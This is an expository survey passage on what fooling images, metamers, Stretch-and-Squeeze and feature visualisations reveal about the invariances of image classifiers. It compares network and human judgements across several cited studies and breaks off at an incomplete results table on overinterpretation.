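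Changing the architecture while keeping the data is more informative. The 17% to 21% transfer between AlexNet and GoogLeNet is roughly 200 times the chance rate, so the two networks must have something in common. The obvious candidate is features learned from ImageNet, but both networks are also convolutional. The drop from 64% suggests that architecture or training method matters as well. How much is unclear, because GoogLeNet was also more accurate (31.3% error against AlexNet's 42.6%), and networks of unequal accuracy disagree more often on ordinary photographs too. The right baseline would be the two networks' rate of agreement on photographs.

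The evolved digits suggest that the networks respond to features of their shared training data. Independent runs repeatedly produced similar designs for 9, 6 and 2, and these fooled both MNIST networks most often. Images evolved for 1 tended to have vertical bars, as real 1s do. The CPPN encoding may account for some of the similarity, because it tends to produce the same regular patterns in every run. A stronger test would keep the architecture and change the data so that the suspected feature no longer predicts the class, for example by removing the blue water from the starfish photographs. If the found image no longer gets high confidence from a network trained on the altered photographs, the feature came from the data.

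Even a feature shared by many networks may not be one that people use. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 of 10,000 evolved images, for each of which at least nine out of ten ImageNet networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 93%. When the other options were random labels, people again chose the networks' label more often than chance, but when the other options were similar-looking alternatives, they chose it less often than chance. Two networks agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The selection exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the researchers removed images that clearly showed their class and based the competing labels on what other people said they saw.

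Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people tend to find that an altered pattern resembles the target class if it is visible, transfers between networks and fools an accurate classifier. The result with random labels fits this, but the resemblance is evidently loose. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that altered photographs which transfer strongly between networks also influence people who see them only briefly. The effect was small, lowering accuracy by less than 10%, and the search for alterations had included a model of the human retina.

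A transfer test can also fail simply because the second network resizes and crops its inputs differently, which a fragile picture may not survive. To check for this before concluding that the two networks have learned different features, one can apply the second network's resizing and cropping to the picture and then return it to the first network. If the first network's confidence also collapses, the test failed because the picture is fragile, not because the networks differ.

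## Finding what the network ignores

A high-confidence image shows what is enough for the network to assign a label. Finding what the network ignores requires changing the image and checking whether the response stays the same. The simplest test is to erase part of a fooling image and classify it again.

### Removing repeated elements

Many of the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for AlexNet repeat one pattern, such as the grid of buttons in the "remote control". The repetition might raise the network's confidence, or it might be there only because CPPNs tend to produce regular pictures. To find out, the researchers erased some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised it, but the remaining copies were enough to produce most of it.

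Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects. AlexNet became more confident that a picture showed a fox as the number of pairs of fox ears in it increased. A network that had learned the structure of a fox should have become less confident, since photographs rarely show many pairs of fox ears.

The search had kept these images because they scored higher than competing images, so almost any change was likely to lower their confidence. A control would alter an equally large area without reducing the number of copies. The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because the softmax is so flat near certainty. Halving the target class's logit lead over a single rival class, from 14 to 7, only lowers the confidence from 0.999999 to 0.9991, so the loss would be easier to see in the logits. Erasing copies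 tests how many parts are needed for high confidence. A test of whether the network uses their global arrangement would keep all the parts and move them around.

### One number or a whole layer

Suppose a classifier gives 99% confidence for "starfish" to both a photograph of a starfish and an orange and blue pattern found by optimisation. The two images can get the same confidence for different reasons, so the match doesn't show that the network ignores everything that distinguishes them. The match is also unsurprising, because the search was designed to raise the pattern's confidence.

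Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish inputs that share a label, inputs that share all their logits, and inputs that share all their activations at some layer. Sharing a layer's activations is the strictest condition and implies the other two. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Matching another image's confidence in one class puts one condition on those values, matching all its logits in an ImageNet classifier puts 1,000, and matching its activations in one of ResNet-50's late convolutional layers puts 25,088.

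A match on thousands of activations is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If every path to the output passes through the matched layer, every later layer matches too. ResNets have shortcuts that skip layers, so Feather and colleagues matched activations only at the stages where all the branches meet.

### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Their search for metamers works as follows:

1. Record the activations A of a photograph at the chosen stage.
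2. Start from faint grey static, with pixel values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05.
3. Use gradient descent on the pixels to minimise ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the activations of the picture being adjusted. The search runs for 24,000 steps. The maximum length of a step starts at 1 and halves every 3,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if it meets two criteria for success.

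Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it met two criteria. First, its activations had to match the photograph's far better than chance. They compared the activations for a million random pairs of training images, and the metamer had to match its photograph more closely than any of these pairs matched, on three separate measures. Second, the network had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label. Very few pictures met the first criterion and failed the second.

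Where the matched stage ended in a ReLU, many units started at zero and supplied no gradient. Feather and colleagues improved the search by computing the gradient as if that ReLU passed every value through. They used no prior, because they wanted only the network to constrain the picture.

They tested ten visual networks, five trained on ImageNet and five pretrained on larger datasets. The reference pictures were 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and keyboard. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. No one saw both a photograph and its metamer. Twenty-two people took part for the first five networks and 21 for the others.

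In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 89% of the photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. Metamers from early stages mostly looked like the original photographs. People's accuracy on the metamers declined from stage to stage, and at the last stages it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. People's wrong answers to the late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so these pictures did not seem to resemble another category.

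The effect also occurs with speech. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two-second speech clips for two networks trained to recognise words. Twenty listeners then typed the word they heard in the middle of each clip, choosing from 793 possible words. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers made from the networks' late stages, and these metamers sounded like noise.

Several obvious explanations for why people could not recognise many of the metamers failed. The activations matched closely, with correlations typically near 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, which makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape.

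Feather and colleagues then tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The 28 other visual networks also generally failed to classify late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly. Across 219 stages of all the visual networks, the metamers that other networks classified correctly were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. The task cannot require a network to ignore these things, since other networks perform it without doing so.

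People might have private invariances too. Nobody can test this with metamers, because the search would need access to a person's brain responses. Feather and colleagues respond that such invariances are at least avoidable, since adversarial training made a network's metamers more recognisable to both people and other networks. Changing the architecture to reduce aliasing (distortion from skipping positions without blurring first) did the same at intermediate stages. These results show that recognition systems can work with fewer private invariances, but they provide little evidence of how many such invariances people have.

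If people cannot recognise a metamer, the network ignores something that people need. But recognising all of them doesn't show that the network ignores the same things people do, because it may ignore very little. For example, a network that passed its input on unchanged would pass the test perfectly, since its metamers would be identical to the original images, even though it couldn't recognise anything itself.

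### Changing the object without changing the logits

Jacobsen and colleagues found excessive invariance in pictures that look like ordinary objects. Most late metamers, by contrast, look like noise, so their invariance could reflect only how a network behaves far from its training data. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns the pixel values into an equal number of outputs without losing any information. The first few outputs are the logits z_s, and the classifier does not use the rest, the "nuisance variables" z_n. A 784-pixel image of a digit would give 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables.

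Since the network also runs backwards, making a metamer takes no optimisation. Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits of picture A and the nuisance variables of picture B, and computed

x = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B))

where F⁻¹ is the network in reverse. The result has exactly A's logits, but it looked like B. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the object changed. The classifier was reasonably good for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, between VGG19's 28.7% and ResNet-18's 30.4%.

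Because the network is invertible, some input must have this combination of logits and nuisance variables, but that input need not look like B. It does look like B, which shows that the variables the classifier ignores contain most of what people need to recognise the object. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced the same effect with approximately matching logits, so the effect does not depend on the invertible design.

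The same picture is also an adversarial example, because it looks like B but gets A's label. The network has ignored a change of object if the picture is compared with A, but has reacted to a change that people would disregard if it is compared with B. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore treat excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity as complementary descriptions that start from different reference pictures.

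They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. An invertible network preserves all the information that a picture x contains about its label y, which can be split as

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and the last term is what the nuisance variables z_n add once the logits are known. Training increases the first term. When the logits already predict the label, the last term is zero and the loss does not encourage the network to use further evidence, even if z_n alone would predict the label just as well. In one of their networks, a new classifier trained only on z_n outperformed the original one.

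The remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, z_n, while training the main network to make this impossible. After this training, swapping the nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" showed how an ordinary training set can cause excessive invariance. The experiment added a single pixel at the left edge of each MNIST digit, in a position that gave away the class. A ResNet made no errors with the pixel in place and 73.8% errors on test digits without it. Because one pixel had been enough during training, the network had learned little about the shape of the digits. An invertible network made 57.1% errors in the same test, and 34.7% with the paper's new loss, which is a large improvement but still far more than a digit classifier normally makes.

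### When protection against small changes goes too far

Training a network to withstand small changes can also make it ignore meaningful ones. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

If a designer wants the network's answer to stay the same under any change of up to 25 pixels, the network has to label the new 5 as a 3. With a limit of 15 pixels, it can label both digits correctly, but it is no longer protected against harmless changes that affect more pixels. For example, shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 3 but can easily change more than 20 pixels along its edges. No limit works for both cases, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how different two digits look.

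Other simple measures of distance have the same defect. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always matched human judgements of similarity would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

To test real networks, the researchers searched for the smallest changes that would make people see a different digit. For each test digit, their program found a similar training digit of another class, aligned the two with small shifts and rotations, and copied over part of the difference. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When the program kept the number of changed pixels small, it succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4,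 the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the manual method on 88%.

An undefended network agreed with people's new labels on 80% of the digits that the first method had successfully changed, while five networks built to resist adversarial changes agreed on only 27% to 58%. Training against larger changes made networks disagree with people more often.

One defended network came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set would stay correct whenever no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On 100 digits that a program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but matched people's labels for only 63%. On 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels for 12%, about what guessing would give. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the correct label never changes within the limit.

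Ordinary test scores do not reveal this problem because MNIST consists of centred, cleaned-up digits and may contain no pairs as close as the altered ones. A network can therefore score well using features that are too crude for digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it is weak evidence that an arbitrary drawing is an 8.

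These results don't necessarily contradict Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, because a network can keep more information in its inner layers and still give the same label over too wide a range of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues looked at which label a network gives within a fixed distance of a digit, whereas a metamer has to match thousands of activations and can be any distance from the original image. The evidence for the trade-off comes almost entirely from MNIST, though Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on ImageNet once networks there can withstand large enough changes.

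### How a prior can hide an invariance

A photograph has an enormous number of metamers. The network determines which pictures are metamers, and people see only the ones the search finds. If a layer has a single unit that adds two neighbouring pixels, the metamers of an even grey patch, (0.5, 0.5), are all the pairs that add up to 1, including the sharp contrast (0, 1).

A search without a prior might start from the noise values (0.3, 0.9). Gradient descent lowers both pixels equally until they add up to 1, and stops at (0.2, 0.8). The pixels still differ by 0.6, as they did in the noise, because the layer does not respond to their difference. A weak smoothness penalty would lead the search to the reference, (0.5, 0.5). The layer gives the same output for grey and a chessboard, but only the search without the penalty shows this.

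A low-frequency prior has the same effect on whole pictures. The reference photograph is always one of its own metamers, and photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. A search that avoids high frequencies therefore tends to return an image closer to the photograph, even if noise would have matched the activations equally well. The network looks more human because the prior supplied information that the activations did not contain.

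Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much this matters. Earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances, and Nanda and colleagues suspected that the choice of loss explained most of the disagreement. They minimised

‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ / ‖g(x₀)‖ + λR(x)

where g gives the activations just before the output layer, x₀ is the reference picture, and R is a regulariser, or penalty, with weight λ. They ran the search with no regulariser, with a "human-leaning" one that favours natural-looking pictures, and with an adversarial one that rewards pictures for looking different from the reference.

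A result counted as aligned with human perception if it looked more like the reference than like the noise the search started from. Three people judged 100 pictures per network from the searches without a regulariser. All three versions were also scored with LPIPS, an automatic measure that compares two pictures by their activations in an ImageNet network. The table gives the percentage of aligned results.

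| Dataset | Network | Training | People, no regulariser | LPIPS, no regulariser | LPIPS, human-leaning | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 96.0 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | Adversarial | 38.8 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | Adversarial | 82.0 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Adversarial | 98.7 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 |
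| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | Standard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | Standard | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Standard | 9.8 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93.2 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 99.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Adversarial | 95.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
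| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Standard | 5.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The human-leaning search raised the standard CIFAR-10 networks' scores from zero to between 21% and 27%. It also narrowed the gap between adversarially trained networks. ResNet-18 led InceptionV3 by 40 points without a regulariser, but by only 14 with the human-leaning one. The adversarial search brought nearly every network's score close to zero. How human a given network appears therefore depends heavily on the search.

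These scores do not isolate the effect of suppressing high frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tried smoothness penalties, blurring and Fourier-space steps, but they took the human-leaning scores from searches that randomly recoloured, scaled and rotated the picture, because those searches gave the best-looking results. Evidence for a frequency effect comes from pictures of random noise, which the human-leaning search failed to reconstruct because they contain so many high frequencies. The same would happen with the two-pixel layer. If the reference is (0, 1), a smoothness penalty pulls the search towards (0.5, 0.5), so the prior now makes the network look worse than it is.

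LPIPS is also a questionable measure here. Without a regulariser, it scored the adversarially trained ImageNet networks between 42% and 56%, while people scored them between 93% and 99.5%. For the standard ImageNet ResNet-18, the average of 17% combines four versions of LPIPS with a standard deviation of 28 points, so most of it must come from a single version. In the adversarial search, LPIPS both guided the optimisation and scored the result, and people did not judge those pictures, so a score near zero may partly reflect flaws in LPIPS that the search exploited.

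Even the scores from people are easy to overrate, because people only had to say whether a picture looked more like a photograph or more like static. A blurry patch with the right colours could pass as a photograph. Feather and colleagues set a harder task, in which people sorted images into 16 categories, and people still failed to recognise many metamers generated from the late layers of adversarially trained networks.

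Feather and colleagues had also tested a smoothness prior by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation penalty, along with a penalty on extreme pixel values, to the search on an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised more of the metamers with the prior than without it, but fewer than for an adversarially trained AlexNet without the prior, and far fewer than for photographs. A prior can therefore hide some, but not all, of the mismatch between a network's invariances and those of people.

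Such penalties also make the activations match less closely. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 pictures matched at AlexNet's first stage met the criteria for a metamer. Anyone who uses a prior therefore has to check the activations again, since a recognisable picture may not be a metamer.

Nanda and colleagues advise comparing networks without a regulariser. This is good advice for ranking networks, because any recognisable content must then come from the activations. However, such a search gives a biased sample of a network's metamers. In the two-pixel example, the result kept the starting noise's component in the direction the layer ignores, and starting from a photograph would have left traces of that photograph. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may favour some metamers over others, which could affect comparisons between networks. It is reassuring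 that Nanda and colleagues' results hardly changed with a different start, although both starts were noise.

A single unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network ignores something people need to recognise an image. Searching for one, with people as the judges, would be a stricter test than either noise or a smoothness penalty.

### Matching several networks at once

If late metamers look like noise because of invariances specific to one network, then a picture that matches several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. They used a set of four convolutional networks (including AlexNet and ResNet-50), a set of four vision transformers, and sets of adversarially trained networks of each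 type. They matched layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

All the sets gave recognisable metamers at the early layers. At the late layers, single networks again gave unrecognisable ones, while the convolutional set gave recognisable ones without an image prior. This supports Feather and colleagues' explanation, though Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability by how other networks classified the pictures.

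Each extra network also adds thousands of conditions, which brings the picture closer to the reference even if the networks have nothing special in common. Repeating the search with retrained copies of a single design would help separate the two effects. But the extra conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because the four ordinary transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. The adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks still often misclassified, so a picture can apparently look realistic and still have lost the features that identify its class.

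### Moving as far from the reference as possible

A metamer search stops once the activations match, so it does not show how far a picture could change. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of Tausani and colleagues, looks for the largest change that leaves one chosen unit's response nearly the same. It needs no gradients, because an evolutionary algorithm adjusts 4,096 numbers that control a pretrained image generator, with 50 candidates per round and at most 500 rounds. The algorithm ranks candidates by how far they are from the reference picture at a chosen layer (the stretch) and how close they keep the unit's response to its original value (the squeeze). A candidate ranks higher if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

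Tausani and colleagues applied this method to 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The reference for each unit was a picture that excited it as much as possible, and the search started from random generator settings. The average pixel distance between the results and their references was 271, compared with about 143 between two photographs from the same ImageNet class. Responses fell by 34% on average, so the units were only loosely invariant to these changes. But the references excite the units more strongly than photographs do, and most of the results still excited their unit as much as the top 0.1% of photographs.

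The kind of change depended on the layer. Pushing the pixels apart mostly altered brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer apart altered texture and colour, and pushing a late layer apart altered the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Tausani and colleagues tested whether the results were still recognisable by showing 25 people pictures for 50 milliseconds and asking them to choose among 12 categories. They also gave the pictures to other networks and compared the pictures with metamers made from the same photographs. The table shows the accuracy of six ordinary networks. Guessing would score 8.3%.

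| Network searched | Layer | Metamers matched at this layer | Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures pushed apart at this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Middle | 93.9% | 47.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Late | 31.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Pixels | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Middle | 99.7% | 72.2% |
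| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Late | 99.4% | 72.1% |

For the standard network, metamers become harder to recognise at later layers, while Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures become easier. People showed the same general trend for the Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures. These results are compatible because the two methods use the layer in opposite ways. A late-layer metamer keeps the late activations the same and lets the pixels change, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes the late activations apart and holds only one unit steady.

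That also helps to explain why it finds such distant pictures. Matching a single response, like matching the confidence in a single class, imposes only one condition and leaves far more freedom than matching a whole layer. Tausani and colleagues report that their pictures lie much further from the reference than metamers do, but they measured this at the layer where the metamers were meant to match the reference, so the metamers' distances should be small by design.

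Those distances were surprisingly large for the standard network. Its late-layer metamers lay 357 units from their references, compared with 385 for two photographs of the same class. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 8 and 239. The standard network's late-layer metamers therefore seem to have matched their references poorly, either because the search had not converged or because the match did not survive later processing. The 31% accuracy for these metamers is a less reliable measure of the network's invariances than the results of Feather and colleagues, who discarded poor matches.

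The objection about priors also applies to Stretch-and-Squeeze. Its generator was trained on natural images, and Tausani and colleagues note that the pictures lack the high-frequency patterns that usually appear in inputs optimised for a standard network. Some of the 78% accuracy at the late layer may therefore come from the generator. Searching for metamers through the same generator would show how much.

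## What a most-confident input says about behaviour on ordinary inputs

The features in a classifier's most confident input explain its confidence on ordinary inputs only if the network processes both in a similar way. For example, a search for the highest "cat" score might produce an image full of whiskers. Few photographs score anywhere near that high, so whiskers may not also make the network confident about ordinary photographs of cats.

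### Do synthesised images activate the same units as photographs?

An image that explains how a network recognises cats should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, in the earlier layers as well as at the output. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this expectation into a test and applied it to Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet:

1. Pick ten classes at random and synthesise ten images for each by maximising the class's unit in the last layer.
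2. Record the activations in every layer for these images and for photographs that the network classifies correctly.
3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images.
4. Rescale the average correlation between synthesised images and photographs of the same class: s = (r_synth − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average for two photographs of different classes. A synthesised cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as another photographed cat does when s = 1, and only as closely as a photographed aeroplane does when s = 0.

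The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, which is not surprising because the search had increased the activation of a unit in the final layer. Other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

To check whether the synthesised images scored badly only because they were unfamiliar, Geirhos and colleagues computed new baselines from NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still resembled each other much more than synthesised images resembled photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not explain the result, though the synthesised images may be further from ordinary photographs than anything in NINCO.

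Part of the low similarity may come from layout. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 activations. A synthesised image with well-formed whiskers in unusual places would activate the whisker units at the wrong positions and score poorly. Averaging each feature over the whole image before comparing would show how much layout matters. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network, ten classes and one way of making the images, but anyone who assumes that networks process both kinds of image in the same way now needs to provide evidence for it.

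Even an image that passes the test can mislead people about what a unit responds to. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. If the unit's synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass, it will pass the test, but people will still think the unit responds to cows.

One response is to stop maximising and instead match the distribution of activations that real photographs produce. For each feature in several layers, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) sorts the activations from the image and from the photographs, then adjusts the image to reduce the difference between the sorted lists. This ignores where in the image the feature occurs. The resulting images should do better on a layer-by-layer comparison, but mostly because the objective is so close to the test. The photographs may also contribute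 features that have no effect on the unit being studied. Grass, for instance, may activate many units in photographs of birds without affecting a unit that detects beaks. *VITAL* therefore weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

A better search would not remove the difficulty, because we can learn little about a function's other values even from its exact maximum and minimum. Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x, with pixel values and responses both between 0 and 1. Suppose an ideal search returns the images with the lowest and highest responses, along with those responses, f_min and f_max. We then want to predict the response to any other image.

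Someone who ignores the images that minimise and maximise f and always guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every method and every function f, another function has the same extremes at the same images, but the method's prediction for it is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some input. This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for monotonic functions.

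Two functions of a single number show why. Let x be the strength of a pattern in an image, from 0 (absent) to 1 (full contrast):

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

Both f₁ and f₂ have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a search can return the same two images for both. At half contrast, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any single prediction for that image is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. We therefore can't tell from the full-contrast image whether a fainter version of the pattern, such as a photograph might contain, has any effect.

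Convex functions are more restricted, because their graphs never rise above the line segment joining any two of their points. For them, the guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range. Two convex functions with the same extremes can still differ in between. One is f(x) = x, and the other stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then follows 2x − 1. At x = 0.7 the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.4, so we can't tell from the extremes alone whether the response is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

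Prediction becomes possible under much stronger assumptions. If f is constant, or a straight-line function of one number, the two extremes determine it. With two pixels, they may not determine even a linear function. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach 0 at the image (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at the all-white image (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

The limits on pixel values cause this ambiguity. When a search maximises a linear score w·x + b within these limits, it sets each pixel to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. If the search instead has no pixel limits and subtracts a penalty λ‖x‖², the best image is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights that can be used to calculate the score of every other image. Geirhos and colleagues mention both changes as ways around their result for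 linear functions. Neither works for a deep network, because its effective weights change from image to image.

A known limit on how steeply f can change also helps. If f can rise by at most L per unit of distance, and its values at the two extreme images differ by exactly L times the distance between them, then f must rise at a constant rate along the line from one to the other. But the limit has to be small for this to work, and adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers can change their answer completely over a tiny distance.

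The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that training tends to produce pairs of networks like f₁ and f₂, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They also show that a model's owner can change what the optimised images depict without materially changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

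If prediction depends on linearity, people should find nearly linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues compared 84 units of Inception-V1 and found weak evidence for this. People tended to understand a unit better when the gradient turned less during the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36), but a second measure of linearity, based on the whole path of the search, showed no relation to how well they understood it.

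### How well the images help people predict responses

Synthesised images may be useful enough without a guarantee that covers every possible function, as long as they usually help people predict what a real network does with real photographs. Several experiments have measured whether they do.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images that activated a feature of Inception-V1 very strongly and very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthesised and 92% when they were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with real photographs as references. When they saw only one reference image,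 they were right 65% of the time with a synthesised image and 73% with a real photograph. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants.

So the synthesised images do contain information about how the network responds to photographs, but ordinary photographs contain more. The comparison favours photographs in one respect, since the reference photographs and the correct answer both came from the images that activate the feature most. We also learn little from the task about everyday inputs, because one of the two new photographs had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, whereas most photographs lie in between.

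The 50% baseline is questionable too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of task with two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could do this by elimination, using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, people had chosen correctly 83% of the time for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are about 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, which puts the transformer ahead. The same correction would probably lower both of Borowski and colleagues' scores, but elimination was possible with either kind of reference, so it is unlikely to explain the whole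 gap between the two scores.

In a harder task, people predict how a change to an image will affect a unit's activation. Supporters of feature visualisation have argued that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to respond, while a photograph also contains things that occur alongside the cause. If so, synthesised images should be especially useful for this task. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each copy. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered the activation least. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

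Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthesised references, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Two rules that use no references, keeping the main object visible and covering the less varied patch, each reached 63%. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the participants. These results don't support the idea that synthesised images are better at isolating causes.

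The method used to make the images also matters, as Fel and colleagues showed with their similar covering test. But how convincing an image looks is a poor guide to how informative it is. In Colin and colleagues' main experiment, people saw a synthesised image alongside photographs and heat maps, then described the feature in words or clicked where they expected it in a new photograph. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 ranked last of six networks in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed.

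The highest-scoring image is not always the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. It reports that, among several runs for a brain area that responds to faces, the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response. The paper recommends choosing examples by eye, which makes them easier to interpret but favours images that fit what people already expect.

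### Confidence without visible content in real images and text

Networks can be confident about small, meaningless fragments of real images, which complicates the case against synthesised ones. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found these fragments by deletion. Starting from a complete CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly chose the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least and set it to a neutral value, until only about 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) kept their original colours.

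The networks classified these remnants almost as accurately as whole images, and with slightly higher confidence. Four people who tried to classify them were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. The remaining pixels in a pizza image were mostly on the plate and the table around it, and those in a giant panda image included bamboo.

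Ninety-five per cent of such an image is blank, so it is hardly an ordinary input. Deletion is also a search, because it selects one subset of pixels from a vast number for its effect on the network. One ResNet-18 classified the 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another network of the same design managed only 25.8% on them, so the subsets depended heavily on the particular network. To find out whether they still contained real information about the classes, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on these subsets alone. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images in per cent.

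| Network | Whole images | Same network, selected 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
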